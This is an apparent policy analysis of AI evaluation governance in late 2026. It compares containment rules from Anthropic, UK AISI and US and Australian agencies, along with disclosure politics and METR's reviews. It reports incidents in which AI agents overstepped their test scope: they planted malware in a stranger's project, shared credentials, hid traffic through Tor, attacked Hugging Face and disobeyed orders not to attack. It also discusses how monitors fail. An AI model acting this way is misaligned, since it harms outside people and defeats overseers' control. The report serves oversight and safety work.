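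Several of the practices address weaknesses that OpenAI's tests had exposed. NIST, NSA and CISA advise testers to use infrastructure only once where possible and to confine communication between agents to intended channels, which would make it harder for agents to build a message board on a shared server. They also recommend restricting network access, ideally to a strict list of permitted addresses, and sending all traffic through a monitored gateway. They tell testers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. After an incident, they advise testers to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents run again, a need shown by OpenAI's hurried restart in July.

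Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the American guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to make those decisions only after hearing about the risks. It also warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. That advice will be hard to follow. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors because people can't read so much data, according to Johnson.

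The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, followed with *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) on 12 November. This guidance has a wider audience, covering any organisation that tests an AI model's hacking ability or tries out a model for use in its own cyber defences. It mainly addresses the senior leaders who authorise those tests. A bank that tries out an agent on its network could cause the same kind of trouble as an AI developer, and would probably have fewer specialists monitoring the test.

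Under the guidance, organisations should work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. They should give agents short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, which would limit the damage if agents shared them, as OpenAI's agents did. They should also practise emergency shutdowns. *Securing AI testing environments* cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and the re-runs of the summer's incidents support that advice.

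### Irregular's white paper and OpenAI's review

Irregular, whose environments had caused problems for several developers, waited for its customers to comment before publishing its own account. It traces their later disclosures to the exercise Anthropic had described first, in which a fictional company shared its name with a real website. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a production database. Irregular normally checks its invented names, but this website was little known and the check missed it. The firm now thinks it should repeat the check before each run, because people register new addresses all the time.

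The firm also plans to write down each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. This addresses the misunderstanding with Anthropic more directly than Anthropic's own conditions do. Staff will read more of the transcripts themselves, and a new internal team will challenge the firm's assumptions about containment.

Irregular did not promise to take its tests offline. It argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, and it proposed a white paper to discuss common standards for access. OpenAI said in August that it would contribute. As of early December, the white paper does not appear to have come out, so Irregular has apparently not yet explained in detail to the public when tests should allow internet access.

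In August, OpenAI announced a review of its arrangements with outside testers, covering isolation, credential handling, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and incident reporting. In October it moved to offline test environments.

### The rules side by side

The table compares Anthropic's conditions, AISI's commitments for its own tests, and the main recommendations of the two sets of government guidance.

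| Rule | Anthropic | UK AISI | NIST, NSA and CISA | *Securing AI testing environments* | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None by default; exceptions settled with Anthropic | Only with a justification; finer network controls | Strict list of permitted addresses where possible; monitored gateway | Assess how agents could misuse network access; limit permissions | All restrict it; Anthropic is strictest |
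| Scope | In every prompt, as instructions | Limit in advance what an agent could do outside it | Clear instructions on scope and restrictions | Don't rely on prompts alone | Differ in emphasis |
| Solvability | Solvable in principle | Solvable by the intended route | Not one of the ten headings | Not a key action | Prominent only with Anthropic and AISI |
| Monitoring | Live, covering reasoning, actions and network traffic | Live, able to flag or block actions | Watch for unexpected activity; test the monitors | Monitoring with human oversight | Agree |
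| Authority to stop | Monitor ends the run and alerts a person | Monitor can block actions | Ways to end activity rapidly; policy set in advance | Operators can stop the test; shutdown rehearsed | Agree on the power, differ on who uses it |
| Notifying those harmed | No condition | Contacted those affected in July; not one of the three changes | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government | Plan the response to incidents | Clearest in the American practices |
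| Later review of transcripts | No condition | Audit of past evaluations | Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Learn from incidents and evaluations | Anthropic silent; others vary |

The rules differ least on how to conduct a run. A tester who followed any of them would restrict the network, watch the agent and have a way to stop it, which is already a large change from the spring.

The differences over stopping matter. In June, OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the test continue. Anthropic's condition would have stopped the run automatically, and someone would have had to choose to restart it. Automatic stops will also end some legitimate runs, but testers can repeat those.

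Anthropic doesn't ask its partners to review their tests afterwards, which is odd because it found all four of its own incidents that way. Live monitoring should reduce the need for later reviews, but monitors can fail, as Anthropic's trials on the Mythos 5 transcript showed. Someone who rereads a transcript knowing how the test ended might catch a problem that the monitor missed. UK AISI released a free tool called Transect this autumn that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

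The lack of a condition on notifying victims is more serious, because victims may never notice a break-in themselves. A partner that discovers one might tell Anthropic and leave the rest to it, or each might assume the other will contact the victim. NIST, NSA and CISA treat coordination with affected parties as a separate practice, and also ask testers to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents to them.

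### The July test under the new rules

In AISI's test of 25 to 28 July, Mythos 5 tried to plant malware in a programmer's project. The test is a useful case for assessing the new rules because it went wrong at several points, most of which AISI has described.

The earliest decision was to give the agents internet access, which AISI wanted so that they could download tools. Under Anthropic's default, the agents would have stayed offline, and none of the actions against real people could have happened. AISI could have put a selection of tools inside the range beforehand. To get an exception, it would have had to show that it could detect and stop a run that left its scope. The request should have failed, because AISI had no live monitoring for this test.

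The exception rule may not have covered the test. Anthropic writes that it will work with evaluators on internet access for "pre-release models", but Mythos 5 had been in use since June. At the end of August, Anthropic was still preparing separate practices for partners with access to that model. Releasing a model doesn't make a dangerous test of it safer, so the rule would work better if it depended on whether the filters are off.

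The American advice to permit only listed addresses might have helped less than it seems, because most of the trouble took place on GitHub. Many security tools are available there, so a list drawn up to let agents fetch tools could easily have included it. AISI would still have needed the finer controls it has since added, which can, for instance, let an agent download a file but not open an account or propose a change to someone's code.

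The prompt was the next weak point, because it didn't cover what the agents could do online. Anthropic and the American agencies both ask for explicit limits. A rule against contacting outsiders might have prevented some of the 19 unsanctioned actions, though probably not all. In AISI's re-runs, even an explicit order not to attack didn't always stop Mythos 5.

Some agents also received the wrong prompt and concluded that they could not solve the task within its scope. AISI's new check that each task is correctly specified should catch this error, provided that staff look at the prompt the agent actually receives. Checking only that the task was solvable in principle would have missed it, because the task itself was solvable. Some agents with the right prompt also misbehaved, so the new check would not have prevented all the misbehaviour.

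A live monitor could have acted up to three days before AISI noticed anything. But Anthropic's rule is to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, and AISI's scope didn't cover the open internet. A monitor with that description might not have flagged a new GitHub account as a violation. The monitoring rule therefore depends on the scope rule, and a tester who adopts one without the other gets less protection than the table suggests.

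The new rules would have changed little after the alert about Tor came in on 28 July, because staff ended every run within the hour and then searched all of them, by machine and by hand. A rule that required notifying developers as well as victims might have shortened the six days before OpenAI heard about the incident.

None of the rules in the table would have helped Sinan Can Demir, the student who spotted the malware, once the agent had reached him. A reporting channel is useful only to someone who knows whom to contact, and he thought he was dealing with a human hacker. Nothing about the accounts linked them to AISI. Hugging Face had the same problem with OpenAI's agents. Testers could reduce the problem by sending agents' traffic from addresses publicly registered to the testers, with a telephone number that somebody answers. Using identifiable addresses would sometimes spoil a realistic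 test, and an agent could try to hide its address, as this one did when it used Tor.

The rules also would not have caught AISI's outdated judgment that open access was an acceptable risk, unless staff had applied them with current models in mind. Having to justify internet access for each test prompts staff to reconsider the risk, but they can also copy the justification from the last test. The best protection against that is probably to require a new decision at fixed points, such as whenever a more capable model arrives.

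### Who can enforce the rules, and who can afford them

None of the government documents is binding. The American practices are voluntary, the Australian publication is guidance, and AISI has said it doesn't want to mandate anything. Testers can ignore them all, and are most likely to do so when following them would take a lot of time or money.

Supporters of voluntary rules can fairly reply that the subject is changing too fast for law. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details of their advice. A statute that copied Anthropic's August conditions would have left out permission to quit, which looked important nine days later. Voluntary rules can also gain force without legislation. Anthropic's conditions are voluntary only in a limited sense, since a partner that refuses them presumably won't get an unreleased model without filters. AISI's proposals may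 become formal standards, and after a future break-in, a court or an insurer could well ask why a tester ignored published advice.

These replies justify starting with voluntary rules, but they don't show that anyone is following those rules. Having someone inspect the environments is a stronger remedy, and the American practices advise companies to work with independent auditors.

Another complaint is that only large organisations can comply. AISI needed several teams, two months and the help of a national security body to make its changes. A small non-profit would have to harden a sandbox, rehearse escapes at length, verify every task and keep someone on call to answer alarms during runs that last more than a day. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations, which is already tight without the new checks. If small testers drop out, developers will depend even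 more on a few specialists such as Irregular.

The conditions burden small testers, but that doesn't justify exempting them, because an agent that deletes a stranger's database does the same harm whatever the tester's size. Anthropic applies the conditions in full only where a partner runs cyber tests in the partner's own environment, so a group that studies deception or bias with the filters on has much less to do. AISI has also published free sandboxing software and parts of its research platform, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AI safety non-profits around the world use AISI's evaluation tools. Developers could do more by giving testers time and paying for shared secure environments. A small tester could also work inside the developer's environment, but it would then have to trust the company it was examining to have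 built the test properly.

Some critics would welcome fewer small testers. Johnson reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on little-known groups such as METR and Redwood Research instead of hiring established security firms. Those firms probably know more about containing an intruder, but testers now also need to understand why a model treats a real programmer as fictional, and security firms don't necessarily know more about that.

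The objection about independence is harder to answer. Anthropic wrote the conditions under which outsiders may examine its models, and a tester that objects has little bargaining power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that even AISI, a government institute, has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company.

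Anthropic's August conditions don't look like a pretext for avoiding scrutiny. They concern how testers contain a model, not what they may measure or publish. A developer that hands over a model without filters also has a duty to the people the model might harm. Public agencies with no model to sell have asked for much the same things, and in places for more. Anthropic also told partners to watch its models for misconduct throughout every run, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to make things easy for itself.

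That defence is weakest on internet access. Anthropic helps decide whether a tester's monitoring is good enough for an online test, so it has some say over which realistic attacks anyone tries with its unreleased models. It may use that power only for safety, but a tester whose request fails can't easily show otherwise. The conditions also give the tester most of the work, although Anthropic wrote the false statement about internet access in Irregular's tests. It would be fairer if both parties approved the prompt and network settings before each evaluation and an independent body decided disputed requests for access.

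## Which governments test first and what they disclose, August to November 2026

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Developers and outside testers had previously arranged access to unreleased models mostly in private, but now two allied governments disagreed about who should test first. The request was consistent with a testing scheme that the US government had completed in August and refused to publish.

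### The June order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

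Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example.

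The 30 days end when the first outside partner gets the model, which may be well before public release. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, American agencies can have a model for a month before AISI sees it. The order doesn't mention foreign governments. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any of them would qualify as trusted partners, and in mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unresolved.

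A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the administration would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that the details are available only to participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

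Outsiders know little about the framework beyond its subject. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports an exemption for cheaper models that anyone can download. Tests of hacking ability would not show whether a model attacks strangers without being asked to, as several did in the summer.

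The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, and within days it received 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed very little. The two sides also reached an agreement in September about further documents, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce the key ones. As of early December, the White House does not appear to have published the framework's text.

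There are good reasons to keep the hacking tasks and the threshold secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. But those reasons don't apply to the procedure. Publishing how long a review lasts, who counts as a trusted partner and what the government does with the results would barely help an attacker. The executive order classifies only the benchmarking.

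Secrecy also favours the companies that have seen the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left developers of open models out of the framework's preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework.

### How voluntary the reviews are

The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to suspend public access. On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". OpenAI launched the model broadly in July, after the administration reportedly approved it.

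The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues from these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached much the same view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

They are right about the pressure, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose public access to its best model will find it hard to refuse a request from the same government. The case that the framework itself works as a licence is weaker, because both events came before officials had finished the framework, and outsiders don't know what happens to a developer that declines. The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the administration acted in near-total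 secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

### The American testing body and its new name

In an October post, UK AISI mentioned an American "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", or CAISSI. This is almost certainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under a new name. That body began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025, which Carvao (2025) read as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Morales (2026) reports in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* that the president told agencies in late September 2026 to stop saying "artificial intelligence". The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the new name above work still labelled CAISI, but doesn't announce the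 change.

The centre is the industry's main point of contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities, mainly in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons. It must also defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. The classified hacking benchmark is a separate process in which the NSA's director makes the decision, so "tested by the US government" could refer to either process.

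Anthropic and OpenAI have given the centre early access since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

In June this work may have become even less visible to the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new order. The centre has since listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyse its intruder. But GLM-5.2 was already available to everyone, so the listing doesn't show whether the centre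 may publish its tests of unreleased American models.

### The request to hold models from AISI

Early in September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models. Anthropic had announced that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners.

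On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior American official effectively confirmed it too, by defending the request in comments to Politico.

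Only Politico's sources attribute the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed that it complied. Kelly counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic withheld from AISI, but that count is based on those reports. It isn't clear whether OpenAI withheld anything.

The reversal has the weakest support. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes it to the Telegraph alone, and neither Trump's representatives nor the companies had replied to Reuters. AISI's results for Mythos 5.1, published on 23 October, are some indirect evidence that the US had softened its position, because the model was originally reserved for American organisations. But AISI received access after the release, so the results don't show that pre-release testing had resumed.

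### Washington's case and London's

The American official told Politico that the request applied "because they're American companies". The more substantial reason, also reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), is that the government wants to secure its own systems before anyone shares the models with partners. If a new model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, defenders benefit from using it first. AISI also tests models without their filters, and each additional organisation that holds an unfiltered model increases the risk that it will leak or escape. AISI's incident in July made that risk harder to dismiss, although OpenAI's tests in the United States had done more damage.

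The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with what happened in the spring, when AISI tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, unless American agencies had tested the model even earlier.

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. AISI has tested for more than hacking, and it publishes much of what it finds, as it did with Mythos Preview. Hospitals and banks could use that information, whereas they couldn't see a classified American result and might not learn that a test had taken place.

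AISI can also catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) begins its *Strengthening EO 14409* proposals with the problem that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. A second institute, using its own tasks and staff, might find an ability that the first failed to draw out.

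The two cases conflict over timing. Outside testers often had a week or two with a model before its release. If AISI has to wait for a 30-day American review, the developer must either postpone the release or let AISI test after it, and competition gives the developer a reason to release first. Simultaneous testing would avoid the delay but remove the American head start.

A head start seems reasonable for the few models that are much better at hacking than any before them, if agencies use the time to repair their systems. Extending it to every new frontier model is harder to justify. If AISI got a model only after its release, the developer would not get a second opinion in time to act on it.

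### What companies must do by law

The executive order can't make a developer submit a model for testing. California and the European Union impose duties on developers, but neither requires them to let a government institute test a model before release.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A company can meet this last requirement by stating that no outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general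 can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days, whether or not the model is on the market. But most kinds of incident the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe.

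The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, but it might still qualify under another category, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That category excludes tests designed to elicit such deception. The exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI designed its tests to elicit hacking rather than deception, but the company could still dispute whether the agents' conduct showed such a risk. The public will learn little from the reports, because the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

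The EU's AI Act goes further on testing by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Both duties apply only to models on the European market, not to ones still in research or development. An explanatory passage also exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

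GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, unlike OpenAI's research model, so the reporting duty arguably covered its part in the attack on Hugging Face, if the harm was serious enough. The exemption for internal use may also be narrower than it sounds, because a company that relies on an unreleased model to write the software it sells might struggle to show that the model isn't essential to its products.

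In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, stated that companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the task force called the requirement a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. A week later the task force began work on a 120-day timetable and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

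| Source of the duty | Testing before release | Reporting incidents | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government review, for hacking ability | No duty in the order | Developers may offer models still in development |
| Task force's statement, October 2026 | No duty reported | Demanded of all AI companies, with no stated penalty | Apparently included, since a model in testing prompted it |
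| California's SB 53 | No prescribed test; developers must publish and follow their own framework | Required, for a narrow list of incidents | Partly covered |
| EU AI Act | Required, but the developer may do it | Required, for serious incidents | Mostly outside |

The US entries in the table may change. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York has also passed laws on frontier models and that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

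### Independent assessors and mandatory tests

In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed keeping the voluntary scheme but adding outside checks. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standards behind the classified tests. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does.

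This would make the tests more reliable without exposing their contents. The assessors would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. The public would still see no results. The published criteria might help more, because they could settle whether and on what terms an allied government's institute can have early access.

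Others want Congress to make testing compulsory. According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer refuses to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. The Service cites one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The Center for American Progress asks for a law with clear requirements for frontier models and a temporary power to restrict them, subject to disclosure and court review.

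The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that developers already submit their models voluntarily and that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The second objection is serious because a government that can block a release could use that power to punish a company it dislikes or to demand changes in what a model says.

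But the events of June weaken it as an argument against legislation. The administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to its models even though there was no testing law, so the lack of a law did not prevent a choke point. A statute could at least set out the grounds for a restriction and give the company a way to appeal. The administration also probably can't create a compulsory scheme on its own. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block mandatory clearance unless the government could point to authority from Congress.

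A better objection is that the tests are too weak to justify approving a release, since a reassuring result doesn't show that a model is safe. A law that let companies release any model that passed would treat weak evidence as an official assurance of safety. Compulsory testing could also make today's methods harder to replace, and it would mean more runs of unfiltered models, with secure containment needed for each run.

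These problems are a much stronger argument against making release depend on passing a test than against compulsory access. Congress could require developers to give qualified testers a minimum period with each frontier model, and to publish who tested it, for how long, with which safeguards removed and what they found, apart from details that would help an attacker. Such a law would burden developers, and it would need an exemption or a cheaper route for small ones. But it would not require anyone to certify a model as safe, and a developer that disliked a tester's findings could not withhold its next model from testers.

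## Who checks the testers and the developers, August to November 2026

No law of that kind was in force, so outside checks on developers still depended on their consent. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise. By mid-November both companies had agreements with evaluators, but the terms were quite different. Over the same months, METR reviewed Anthropic's written case that its models posed little danger and found the evidence weak.

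### What makes an outside assessment independent

Outside assessors are rarely independent in every respect. How far readers can rely on them depends on who pays them, who chooses the questions, how much access they get, and who may redact, delay or publish the findings.

An assessor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, therefore calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and assessors, and an urgent search for other ways to pay assessors. Working for free reduces the dependence but doesn't end it, because the developer still supplies the models and often the computing power and office space.

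If a developer chooses the questions, the answers can be accurate but still miss important issues. The summer investigation by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, for example, did not cover how staff had handled the warnings.

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts assessments into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper placed the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level and described the top two as not yet achievable.

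Developers have secrets worth protecting, so some right to redact is reasonable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a narrow right, under which the assessor would keep control of the rest of the report and tell readers whether the redactions matter to its conclusions.

Delaying publication is a milder form of control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that managers ignored an alert, which is of little use to an attacker.

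Some developers also keep a veto over publication. A veto can influence a report even if the developer never uses it, because the assessors know about it while they write.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents

By early September METR had agreed to investigate the four break-ins that began in Irregular's test environments. According to Anthropic, the agreement gives METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, which the two sides can agree to extend. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

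These terms are much better than the ones METR had at OpenAI in the summer. Its investigators there had six days on site and, as Charnock and colleagues note, could not query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. Eight weeks should be enough to design experiments and repeat them. The weak point is the extension, which Anthropic could refuse despite its stated intention.

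The agreement let METR check claims that had rested on Anthropic's word. For example, Anthropic had relied on Claude to look for further incidents, and METR could examine a sample of the transcripts by other means. METR's remit also includes the January incident involving Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had assessed only provisionally. But Anthropic's description of the agreement mentions only its own transcripts and employees. Without access to Irregular's staff and records, METR would learn about that firm's part in the misunderstanding mostly from Anthropic, its customer.

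METR also planned to review UK AISI's incident. AISI had already admitted its main mistakes, but an outsider can report more credibly on whether the admission was complete.

### Anthropic's case that its models were safe

Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological weapons.

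Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. Some are about ability, such as the claim that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities. Others are about inclination, for example that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also claims that protections such as monitoring and sandboxes would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

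On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the situation in July and the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

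This limits what a developer can claim from its tests. Anthropic could cite METR's support for the claim that its models were probably not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but not for a claim that testing had shown them to be well behaved. The claim about capability gets weaker with each more capable model and will eventually fail. Anthropic will then need good evidence about its models' inclinations or its safeguards, and METR found that evidence lacking.

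Even the claim about ability depends partly on judgement. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to quickly find an upper limit to its abilities, but the tasks weren't enough to establish one. METR instead relied on the general trend and limited information from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

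About seven weeks later, Mythos 5 was trying to plant malware in a stranger's software. METR had tested the model before release, but its tests measured research and programming ability, not that danger. The word "low" can also mislead. Anthropic and METR were both estimating the risk of a catastrophe, and a model can be low-risk in that sense and still break into a company's database.

The October review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR says it made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and altered none of its conclusions. This suggests that METR was willing to criticise a company that could have blocked its review, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have allowed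 a finding that the risk was high.

### More access and more redactions

METR published the results of a deeper inquiry on 5 November. Anthropic had given it extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

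This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That is a broad right, because access to such information is the assessor's main advantage. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

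METR had seen relatively little in October and far more by November. Readers could see everything it wrote in October, but they had to take most of the best evidence in November on trust. When an assessor has deep access, readers have to trust the assessor instead of the developer, which is an improvement if the assessor has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and researchers can't develop safety standards from judgements whose basis they can't see. A financial auditor can keep a client's books private because other accountants know which rules the auditor applied. AI assessors have no such rules yet, so redactions do more harm. In its own report, METR acknowledges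 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which supports the point.

When an assessor can discuss the details, readers can judge for themselves how serious a report's faults are, as an earlier review shows. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic's case rested partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

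### Assessors inside the developers' offices

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded assessor, who works in the developer's offices with access to its internal systems and staff, would have had a chance of catching it.

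METR tried out the idea at Anthropic in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also want assessors to get the same access as employees who do similar work, and developers to explain any request they refuse.

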